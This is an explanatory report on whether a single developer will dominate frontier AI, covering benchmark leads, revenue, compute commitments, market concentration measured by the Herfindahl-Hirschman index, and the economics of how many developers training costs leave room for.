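# Will One Developer Dominate Frontier AI, and Would One Be Better Than Several?

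## What it would mean for one developer to dominate

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These are large models that learn from vast amounts of text, code and images, and that now write software, answer questions and carry out long office and research tasks. A *frontier developer* is a company or project whose best system is the most capable in existence or close to it. Debates about AI policy often fail to separate how many frontier developers there will be from how many there should be.

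The forecast is about whether one developer will pull far ahead of the others or several will stay close together, assuming no law strictly limits how capable AI systems may become. The judgement is about whether one leading developer or several would be better for safety, for the spread of power and for people's access to the technology. A person can coherently expect the cost of computing to force out all but one company, consider that dangerous, and want competition authorities to act early. It is also coherent to expect five close rivals for decades, fear a race among them, and want a government to merge them.

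Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) treats these questions separately (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any cognitive task a person can). The research group finds the arguments that a single project is inevitable unconvincing. It also guesses, with much hesitation, that a single project would be worse than several because it would concentrate power. Forethought concedes that if a single project were inevitable, there would be no point in asking whether several would be better, and the effort should go into getting a good single project early.

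### The developers and what they depend on

Three companies led frontier AI in late 2026. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behind them. Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Chinese companies such as Baidu also build large models. Observers disagree about who is in contention. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) calls the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026), published eight days later, uses the same phrase in its title but describes OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap" (a down round is a sale of shares at a lower valuation than the last).

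The companies differ a good deal in what they own and how they are funded. Google designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud business (renting out computers in its data centres) and can draw on the profits of its parent, Alphabet. Meta gets most of its money from advertising. SpaceXAI has enough data-centre capacity to rent some of it to Anthropic. Anthropic runs Claude mostly on machines that belong to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, and investors funded its growth until it listed its shares in November 2026. OpenAI grew with Microsoft's money and cloud. It still depends on private investors, since it lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), and has put off its own listing until 2027.

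### Four things that people call dominance

"Dominate" may mean that a developer has the best model, has the largest share of sales, controls the most *compute* (the processing power that trains and runs AI models), or has enough power over others that they cannot refuse its terms. In the third quarter of 2026, no developer dominated in all four senses.

OpenAI had the best model by the broadest measure, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single scale. Its GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

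Anthropic, meanwhile, sold far more, taking in about $17 billion in the quarter against OpenAI's $10 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. Mint's *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* notes that the two figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the full value of each sale through a cloud partner as revenue, while OpenAI subtracts the partner's share. This difference is very unlikely to change which company is ahead. Sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds made up 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, according to a Reuters report in 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*. If that proportion still held, the partners would have to keep nearly nine-tenths of those sales for the two companies' revenues to be equal. By yet another measure, popularity with the public, no chatbot had beaten OpenAI's ChatGPT.

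Compute is harder to rank, because renting it differs from owning it. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at about $750 billion. Counts vary with what they include. For Anthropic, Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, find at least $475 billion in cloud purchases and as much as $750 billion with leased chips. By any of these counts, Anthropic has secured an enormous supply, but it rents that compute. It will pay up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, a competitor, at roughly $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Anthropic's share prospectus, as excerpted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

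So the company with the larger sales had rather little power over anyone. Herrera and Kahn report that many of its customers may cut their use or leave with limited or no notice. Its suppliers have more power over it. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that cloud providers with their own AI models might favour those models in pricing, placement or access to computing capacity.

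Power over others is the sense of dominance that matters most in judging whether one developer would be better than several. Its most extreme form is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals, including states. No developer has anything like this today. If one ever did, it would also matter who controlled the company. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that a single special share at Anthropic carries 50.1 percent of the votes on normal matters, and that the founders decide collectively how to cast them.

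From here on, *dominance* means a lasting lead that rivals cannot close with the money and effort available to them. Being in first place is not enough, because a single product release can change who leads. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google led the Artificial Analysis ranking until Claude Fable 5.2 passed it in November.

### Time leads and capability leads

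A developer's lead can be measured in two ways. Its *capability lead* is how much more its best system can do than the follower's at the same moment. Its *time lead* is how many months the follower takes to match what the leader can do today. If L(t) and F(t) are the leader's and follower's scores on some scale at time t, the capability lead is L(t) − F(t), and the time lead is the shortest delay d for which F(t + d) reaches L(t).

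A developer's lead in time and its lead in capability are linked by the follower's speed. If the leader is 5 points ahead and the follower gains 15 points a year, the time lead is four months. If both speed up to 60 points a year and the follower stays four months behind, the gap grows to 20 points. A follower can therefore stay the same number of months behind while falling further behind in capability, which is why forecasters who expect very fast AI progress worry about leads of a few months.

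How much a gap in points matters depends on the scale. One widely used ranking is based on people comparing two models' answers, without reference to any test. A model that leads by D points has a 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) chance of winning a comparison. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), an economic study of the AI market, applies this formula to the two leading models of November 2024, which were 37 points apart. The higher-ranked model would be expected to win 55.3 percent of the time, so the two were close substitutes for most buyers. With a 400-point lead, it would be expected to win about 91 percent of the time.

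Public rankings also leave out models that companies have not released. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an internal series that tracks each OpenAI model's error in predicting the next piece of text. As Parekh reads the chart, GPT-6.2 Astra has an error of about 0.76 and an unreleased model about 0.73. Each company computes this figure on its own data, so outsiders cannot use it to compare OpenAI's unreleased model with Anthropic's or Google's. If leads grow inside the laboratories first, they will appear in public rankings only later.

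Followers can use two methods to shorten a leader's time lead without repeating all of the leader's spending. They can start from an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters (its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone may download and run. They can also use *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it gains part of the stronger model's ability.

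### Market concentration

*Market concentration* is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales, use or inputs. Economists usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares.

- Four equal firms: 25² + 25² + 25² + 25² = 2,500.
- One firm with 70 percent and three with 10 percent each: 70² + 10² + 10² + 10² = 4,900 + 300 = 5,200.

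A pure monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Squaring the shares gives large firms disproportionate weight, so the leader in the lopsided market accounts for 4,900 of the 5,200 points. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, which is four in the even market and about 1.9 in the lopsided one. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, so even four equal developers would exceed that threshold.

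The index depends on how market share is measured. Vinod Khosla, one of OpenAI's earliest backers, argues that tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) are a better measure of leadership than revenue, as Asianet Newsable reports. OpenAI has cut its token prices and, he says, is gaining share of tokens. He has an obvious interest in the answer, but low prices can indeed make revenue understate how much a developer's models are used. The index also doesn't measure turnover. If the firms with 70 percent and 10 percent swapped places every year, it would stay at 5,200.

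Concentration can also differ sharply between layers of the industry. Korinek and Vipra described fierce competition among model makers in 2024, but also reported an estimate that Nvidia held 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs. That share alone gives an index above 9,600. This somewhat overstates Nvidia's hold on AI computing as a whole, because that market excludes Google's own chips.

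Several processes could turn a contested field into a concentrated one. A *natural monopoly* is a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more. Model-making has some features of one, because training is expensive and serving one more customer costs little. Two firms that train equivalent models therefore pay the high training cost twice. *Tipping* is the shift of a contested market to one or very few firms, after which challengers find it hard to return. Korinek and Vipra base their account on the digital platforms of the early 2000s, when many firms entered and lost money for years before a shake-out left the survivors with monopoly profits. They add a mechanism that those platforms lacked, an *intelligence feedback loop*, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. A company with the best internal models would then improve faster than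 its rivals, provided that further progress does not become harder too quickly.

### Rules that limit capability

The forecast includes a legal condition that is narrower than it sounds. It concerns only *capability regulation*, which means binding rules on how capable developers may make a system, or on the conditions under which they may make it more capable. The plainest example is a ceiling on training compute, which limits the number of calculations a developer may use to train one model. Another is a licence to train, and Forethought suggests a version in which developers need a central body's approval before they train significantly more capable AI. A law could also require a developer to halt once tests show that its model has crossed a defined danger threshold, for example in its ability to help make biological weapons.

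Most laws that affect AI do not limit how capable a model can be. Disclosure rules require a developer to publish certain facts about its model, audit rules let outsiders inspect the work, and liability rules make the developer pay for harm. Any of these may slow a company down, and a harsh enough liability rule might deter it from training a model at all. Voluntary promises do not count as limits either, since a company can withdraw them. On Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own initiative but will slow its progress only if the whole industry does.

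Antitrust law deals with the number and conduct of firms. It can block a merger or stop a supplier from shutting out a rival without limiting how capable a system anyone may build. Some proposals come close to limiting capability. Forethought has suggested requiring the leader to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute (a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms) used for its best model. This rule would limit how far the leader could get ahead of its rivals, but not how capable its systems could become, so it belongs with competition policy.

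### A market winner and a centralised project

A single leader could arise in two ways. One company might win in the market, with its rivals still in business but behind it. Alternatively, a *centralised project* might form, meaning one AI programme that merges or replaces competing ones, usually under a government. Writers often apply arguments about one to the other, but many of those arguments do not carry over.

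*Racing* means moving faster or taking less care than one would otherwise choose, for fear that a rival gets there first. Forethought expects a merger of all Western projects to reduce racing among them, since no separate competitors would remain, though teams inside the project might still compete. A company that wins in the market still has competitors, who may cut corners to catch up, and the winner may cut corners to stay ahead unless its lead is long enough for it to relax. The hope that one American project would extend the lead over China also applies less well to a market winner, because it rests largely on pooling all Western compute, and winning the market would not give a company all of that compute.

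A centralised project and a private winner also pose different dangers. Forethought worries about a centralised project partly because it would become entwined with the US government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. A private winner might be just as rich and still face prosecutors, antitrust suits and a government with its own interests. Economies of scale may reduce the number of projects, though, as Forethought notes, not necessarily to one. They are evidence about markets and don't show whether a government will step in. Governments can also involve themselves deeply in AI through defence contracts and public-private partnerships without merging developers.

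"One developer" also leaves open how much of the supply chain that developer controls. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* describes a hypothetical industry with a single company at each of five stages: chips, operating systems, training data, base models and fine-tuning (the later training that adapts a model to particular uses). None of the companies has a direct competitor to race against, and any of them can slow the others down if AI begins to look dangerous. If one company controlled all five stages, slowing down would depend on that company's caution alone. A supplier can slow its customers only if they have no alternative. Anthropic buys from several cloud providers, so no single one could easily stop it, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, whose factories Anthropic names in its prospectus as a significant vulnerability, would be far harder to replace. Google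 designs chips, runs a cloud and trains models itself. As the only frontier developer, it would depend on fewer outside companies than Anthropic would in the same position, although the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be 10,000 in both cases.

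## How long any developer has stayed ahead

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it remained the most capable language model for about a year. No model since has held first place for even four months. People who expect several developers to stay close together often rely on this record. Most of it comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra narrowly led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The record looks different if one counts companies instead of models, and it covers only what companies have made public.

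### How the index combines benchmarks

Any one benchmark is useful for a limited time. When the best models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores bunch together near 100 percent and no longer show which model is better. Epoch AI gets around this by fitting a curve to each benchmark. The curve gives the expected score of a model with capability C:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

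D is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability at which a model scores 50 percent) and a is the steepness of the curve. On a benchmark with a steepness of 0.2, a model 5 points above the difficulty should score 73 percent, and a model 10 points above should score 88 percent. At 30 points above, the expected score is 99.8 percent, and further gains in capability barely raise it.

Epoch estimates every model's capability together with every benchmark's difficulty and steepness, using all the scores it has. This works because some models have been tested on both old and new benchmarks, which puts those benchmarks, and every other model tested on either, on the same scale. Epoch leaves a model out until it has results from at least four benchmarks. It also runs some of the tests itself, because developers may publish only their most flattering scores.

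Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Leads can therefore be compared in points but not in percentages. Subtracting 100 from every score would lose no information, but it would turn a lead of 160 to 150 (6.7 percent) into one of 60 to 50 (20 percent). DeLong relies on such percentages in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* when he suggests that if the top model's edge really has shrunk from 26 percent to 6 percent, AI is no longer a winner-take-all business.

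Leads make more sense in months than in points. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At that rate, Astra's 2-point lead over Fable 5.1 equaled about seven weeks of progress. Points also correspond loosely to the length of task a model can handle. When Epoch launched the index, models that scored 5 points higher had roughly double the METR time horizon, which measures how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time.

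When the top models' scores are close, their ranking is uncertain. In mid-2026 Epoch's index scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, with uncertainty ranges that overlap almost completely (158.4 to 170.3 and 158.2 to 169.2). Epoch has since rebuilt the index on a Bayesian model, a statistical method that starts from explicit assumptions and updates them with data. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified ranges and allows direct comparisons between models.

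Perfect scores are still a problem because the curve never reaches 100 percent, so a model would need unlimited capability to achieve one. The usual remedy is to clip the score to something slightly lower, but Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on how Epoch does this. The strongest models are the most likely to get perfect scores, so the clipping method probably matters most in the comparisons that decide who is first.

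### Who has been first

Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, first place changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay after GPT-4's, at just over three months.

These figures count models, so GPT-5 Pro replacing GPT-5 counts as a change at the top even though OpenAI made both. By the scores in Epoch AI's tables, OpenAI had the top public model for all but about six weeks of the 21 months from September 2024 to mid-June 2026. Google took the lead twice in that time, with Gemini 2.5 Pro for about two weeks in spring 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro for about three weeks late that year. Anthropic came very close in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and scored 0.3 points lower.

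Rivals kept catching up with OpenAI, so its long run in first place did not amount to dominance. The table shows how long it took another developer to release a model that scored at least as high as each of four leading OpenAI models. The delays are calculated from Epoch's scores and release dates.

| OpenAI model | ECI score | Matched by another US developer | Matched by a Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|---|
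| o3 (April 2025) | 147.1 | Grok 4, after 2.8 months | Kimi K2.5, after 9.4 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, after 3.4 months | GLM-5.1, after 8 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 154.7 | Claude Opus 4.6, after 1.8 months | Not by mid-June 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 157.9 | Claude Opus 4.8, after 2.8 months | Not by mid-June 2026 |

OpenAI's lead over its nearest rival stayed at about two to three and a half months, and three different companies were the first to catch up at different times. OpenAI kept its lead because it usually had another model ready by the time a rival caught up.

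### The frontier at the end of 2026

By December 2026 OpenAI no longer had first place to itself. All three leading American developers had released new flagship models in November: Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on November 10, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon on November 18 (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on the ECI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also places these two models at the top of the index. It tested them and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of the six met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

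Other rankings break the tie in different ways. PYMNTS reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. That lead depends on how much computing the model uses on each question. With Fable 5.2 one step below its maximum setting, the leading models tie at 62, according to Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on the researchers' own benchmark of 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to be worth the most, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. They also found Astra weak at software engineering. Google's models win some comparisons too. Anthropic's own results, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, show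 Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of Fable 5.2 at automating business workflows (53.9 percent to 51.4 percent) but well behind it at programming (61.2 percent to 69.9 percent).

A customer could reasonably choose any of the three companies, depending on the work. In early December, Mowshowitz was still using an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, for most purposes (*AI #197*).

### The developers further back

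In a September 2023 draft, the economists Korinek and Vipra wrote that GPT-4 alone had a significant technological lead. In a later version of the paper, they reported that by November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 when people compared the models' answers.

That is a big change in fourteen months, but passing an old model is easier than catching the leader. The original GPT-4 had a rating of 1,186 by then, and OpenAI's newest model had 1,340. A developer that had only just matched the original GPT-4 would have lost about 71 percent of its comparisons with the leader. The top developers were much closer together. OpenAI's model would have beaten the fourth-ranked one, from Anthropic, only 57.7 percent of the time.

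Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, was third in that ranking. Musk had founded it in March 2023, and Korinek and Vipra took its rise to the top three within 17 months as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market. Grok 4 drew level with o3 in July 2025, but xAI then fell behind. Grok 4.3 Beta scored 148.9 on the ECI in April 2026, less than GPT-5 had scored eight months earlier. GPT-5.5 Pro came out within a week and scored more than 12 points higher, which is over ten months of progress at the usual rate.

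Meta fell behind and then partly caught up. Its Llama 4 models disappointed in 2025, and it rebuilt its AI research around a new laboratory. The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, scored 154.6 in April 2026, about level with what OpenAI had released four months earlier. Microsoft and Amazon sell a great deal of AI but mostly rely on other companies' models, as Pejic notes, so they are hardly frontier developers.

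Chinese developers have stayed a fairly steady distance behind. They took eight or nine months to match o3 and GPT-5. In mid-June 2026, the best Chinese model in Epoch's list was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, with 153.2 points, 8 behind GPT-5.5 Pro. At 14 points a year, that is a gap of about seven months. By the rough conversion to time horizons, GPT-5.5 Pro could handle tasks about three times as long. Buyers whose tasks need the longer horizon would hardly treat the two models as substitutes, even though the lag is only seven months.

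The best open-weight models also come from China. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 in June 2026, seven months after Gemini 3 Pro passed that level. Alibaba, by contrast, offers Qwen3.7-Max only as a service, as it does Qwen4-Max, which it launched in November. The open-weight lag and the Chinese lag are therefore similar, but they could diverge if more Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

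Neither lag is known precisely. Epoch's range for GLM-5.2 is 149.0 to 159.7, which, taken at face value, would put the model anywhere from less than two months to about ten months behind the frontier. Epoch also sees some evidence that the developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to do well on benchmarks. If so, the index understates the true lag.

### Sales

OpenAI's early technical lead brought it most of the generative AI market in 2023, according to Korinek and Vipra, when one estimate put that whole market at only $3 billion. In November 2024, OpenAI still had a significant lead in users and revenue, although its technical lead had shrunk to a few percentage points in head-to-head comparisons. Korinek and Vipra attribute its continued lead in users and revenue to its having been first.

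OpenAI then lost the lead in revenue, although it had the top public model for most of the period. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI in October 2026. Those figures fit the two companies' third-quarter revenues of about $17 billion and $10 billion. Anthropic's quarterly figure comes from its amended share prospectus, for which it is legally answerable to investors. OpenAI has filed its prospectus confidentially, so outsiders have only press reports of its results.

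The most likely explanation is that businesses buy AI for particular kinds of work, especially programming, rather than for general capability. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was ahead of Astra at software engineering even when it trailed on the overall index. Pejic adds that OpenAI concentrated on consumers first. ChatGPT remains the leading chatbot for the public, though he says its lead is shrinking quickly as Google builds Gemini into its search engine and phones.

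Pejic cites a much-quoted Menlo Ventures estimate that Anthropic now receives 55 percent of what businesses spend on language models through APIs, which let one company's software use another company's model. Menlo puts this at nearly double OpenAI's share. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and gains when people believe that Anthropic is winning. Revenue figures make it very plausible that Anthropic leads among businesses, but they don't confirm the exact share. The measure also misses much of what Google sells, because Google bundles AI into its office software and cloud contracts. This makes Google's market position the hardest of the three to establish, and API spending almost certainly understates it.

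Chinese developers are much further behind in sales than in capability. The six leading ones (ByteDance, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax) have combined annualised revenue of about $11 billion, roughly a tenth of what Anthropic and OpenAI earn together. ByteDance earns the most, $4 billion. A developer that stays seven months behind may therefore be close enough to worry a government without taking much business from the leaders.

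### How concentrated is the market?

The answer depends heavily on what one counts. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for each layer of the AI supply chain. For the use of frontier models, the index is about 1,150, equivalent to between eight and nine equal firms and well below the 1,800 threshold for high concentration. He concludes that people debating competition in AI are looking at the wrong layer. The index is far higher for suppliers: 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory, which three firms make, 8,100 for the advanced packaging that joins chips together, and 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced chips.

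Model developers are much more concentrated by revenue than by usage. Among the eight companies in Epoch's comparison, Anthropic has 56 percent of revenue and OpenAI 34 percent, which produces an index of about 4,350. This is too high for the market as a whole, because the comparison leaves out Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. But the index would still be about 3,060 if Google were added with AI revenue equal to OpenAI's. Akimitsu is right that a single Dutch or Taiwanese supplier controls more of its market than any model developer does, but his conclusion that the model layer is only modestly concentrated doesn't hold for revenue.

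Usage and revenue diverge because cheap and free models get a lot of use but bring in little revenue. Revenue better predicts which developers will be able to pay for the next generation of models. Usage is more useful for estimating how many people would be affected if a developer changed its terms.

American companies take about 91 percent of the revenue in Epoch's comparison and Chinese companies about 9 percent, so grouping by country gives a concentration index of roughly 8,300. Including Google would raise it further. A market can thus have several competing developers and still depend almost entirely on one government's laws, which matters for anyone who wants several developers in order to spread power.

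Counting released models would make the industry look far more competitive than any of these measures do. Epoch lists GPT-5.4 Nano, a small and cheap model, separately from GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 11 points more. A count would weight them equally, and would give a Chinese developer with three minor releases more weight than an American one with a single flagship. It also wouldn't reflect how much people use each model or whether its developer could afford to build another.

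### Models outside the public rankings

Public rankings compare only released models, and companies decide when to release them. In 2024 OpenAI repeatedly released an update soon after a rival took first place from it in the human-preference ranking, for example after Google overtook it in early August. Korinek and Vipra suggest that the timing may not have been a coincidence. If OpenAI had improved models waiting, some of its apparent losses of the lead were partly due to its release schedule.

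The history of o3 supports this suspicion. According to Epoch, OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, and released it on April 16, 2025. In between, Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place from o1 with a score of 144.6. The released o3 scored 147.1. Unless OpenAI improved o3 a great deal during those four months, it already had a better model than Google's when Google took the lead. OpenAI's long run at the top would then have had one interruption instead of two.

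By late 2026 companies were also restricting models for safety reasons. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic offers it only to organisations that pass its checks and to some business customers. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. In testing, that model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox web browser. These restrictions probably barely distort a general index, since Fable and Mythos share most of their abilities. But they make public rankings a poor guide to who leads in hacking or biology, the fields where a lead would be most dangerous.

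Some systems have no public version. Epoch lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a conjecture in quantum computing that had been open since 2008. The proof is weaker evidence of a hidden lead than it sounds, because the unreleased model may have been Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released two days after the report appeared on November 7.

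Leaders and followers can both hold back models, so public scores understate a lead only when the leader is holding back more than its rivals. Suppose the leader is 2 points ahead in public, a lead of seven weeks, and has an internal model 5 points better than its public one. If the follower's internal model is also 5 points better than its public one, the true lead is still 2 points. If the follower has no better internal model, the true lead is 7 points, or six months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have unreleased models, which makes the size of the lead more uncertain but doesn't show who benefits.

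### What short leads in the past say about the future

Seventeen changes of leader don't rule out a fairly substantial risk that one developer will break away. Even if we generously treat each change as an independent test with a 16 percent chance of a breakaway, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in seventeen changes.

The assumptions are too generous, because most of the changes didn't test whether a rival could catch the leader. Between September 2024 and mid-June 2026, only four leads ended with another developer taking over, two held by OpenAI and two by Google. Even if each had a 50 percent chance of becoming a lasting lead, there would still be a 6 percent chance that none did.

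The steadiness of the time leads is better evidence. On each of the four occasions in the table, American rivals took two to three and a half months to match OpenAI's best model, while spending grew enormously and the frontier moved more than 10 points. If one company had been pulling away, the delays should have lengthened, but they didn't. This is a good reason to expect the leader in early 2027 to have a rival within a few months of it. It is a weaker reason to expect the same in 2030, because followers must still be able to afford the next models and learn how to build them, and the leader must not gain too much from using its own AI in research. Those conditions may change.

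The longest lead on record came at the beginning, when OpenAI had bet on large language models earlier than anyone else and its rivals had to change direction before they could catch up. Even Google, which had invented the transformer, the design these models use, was taken by surprise. Korinek and Vipra noted in November 2024 that a significant breakthrough could put OpenAI or another laboratory far ahead again.

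## How many developers the cost of compute leaves room for

A developer that wants to stay close to the leader has to keep paying for new models. If each generation costs more than the last, some developers will eventually be unable to pay, however good their researchers are. This is the main economic argument for expecting one developer to dominate. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded that the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly.

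A developer pays for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, before it earns anything from the model. That bill is the same for one customer as for a billion. A $10 billion training bill comes to $10 a question if the model answers a billion questions, and one cent if it answers a trillion. Answering each question adds relatively little to the cost. These are economies of scale. There are also economies of scope, according to Korinek and Vipra, because a single model can edit text, check computer code and plan holidays. A company that wanted to serve only one of those markets with an equally capable model would still have to pay most of the training bill.

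A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can always serve more cheaply than two. Economists call its costs subadditive. If every developer pays a fixed cost F and then c for each use, one developer can serve Q uses for F + cQ, while two developers splitting those uses pay 2F + cQ in total. The single developer is cheaper by F, whatever the size of the market.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reject the conclusion. They compare a model to a factory that makes ping-pong balls. Once the first factory reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to build another as cheaply as the first firm could. The comparison is weak, because a developer that runs out of capacity can rent more chips and copy its existing model onto them, while a rival must first train its own. But Goldstein and Salib are right that the fixed cost matters only relative to demand. If training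 takes 1 percent of what customers pay, doing it twice is a small waste that many companies can afford. A market can therefore be a natural monopoly under the strict definition and still have room for several firms.

### The survival condition

Call a developer's *margin* the money it takes from customers minus the cost of serving them. Let M(N) be the total margin that N developers earn over one generation of models, and let F be what each of them must spend to build the next. If they share the margin equally, all N can continue only if

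M(N) / N ≥ F

The market has room for the largest N that meets this condition. An extra developer makes the condition harder to meet because the margin M(N) is split among more companies, and competition shrinks that margin by pushing prices down.

In an invented example, a monopolist would earn a margin of $300 billion, and each additional competitor would reduce the total margin by a fifth, so N developers would together earn M(N) = 300 × 0.8^(N−1) billion dollars. Building the next generation of models costs $60 billion.

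| Developers | Total margin ($ billion) | Margin for each ($ billion) | Enough to pay $60 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | Yes |
| 2 | 240 | 120 | Yes |
| 3 | 192 | 64 | Yes |
| 4 | 153.6 | 38.4 | No |

Three developers survive. If F then triples to $180 billion while margins only double, three developers would earn less than F, at $128 billion each, but two would earn $240 billion each, so the market has room for two. If margins quadruple instead, three developers would earn $256 billion each and all survive, but a fourth would reduce earnings to $153.6 billion each, which is less than F.

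The number of developers that can fit depends on the ratio of a monopolist's margin to fixed costs, F. With these numbers, the ratio must be at least 2.5 for a second developer, 4.7 for a third and 7.8 for a fourth. The ratio began at 5 in the example, so fixed costs would have to more than double relative to margins before only one developer was left.

Korinek and Vipra describe the same two effects without the formula. They say that rising investment requirements reduce the number of developers a market of a given size can support, but that better models also enlarge the market, and that it is unclear whether the requirements or the market will grow faster. They cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier training runs had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. Margins would also have to triple every year to leave the number of developers unchanged.

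Training costs can't keep tripling every year indefinitely. Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in compute in 2023, and tripling that every year gives about $280 billion in 2030 and about $850 billion in 2031. Korinek and Vipra mention the possibility of trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade, but they expect growth in training costs to slow as those costs become a significant part of the whole economy, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

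### Price wars and unequal shares

The result depends a lot on how hard developers compete on price. If each extra competitor reduced the total margin by 70 percent instead of 20, two developers would share $90 billion and neither could pay $60 billion. In the extreme case, called Bertrand competition, rivals with identical products cut prices until they only just cover the cost of serving customers, which leaves nothing to pay for the next model. Fierce price competition today is therefore poor evidence that many developers will survive.

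In November 2024 Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to Bertrand's case. Prices have since fallen much further. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026). Customers' bills may not have fallen, because AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. In mid-2026 developers began offering discounts of up to 75 percent. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* interprets the price war as a bet that it will end and the survivors will then collect monopoly profits, as Google did in search.

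In response to the natural-monopoly argument, Forethought says that if revenue is more than double the cost of training, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. It adds that competition may produce enough extra innovation to justify the duplicated spending, and that antitrust law works against monopolies by default.

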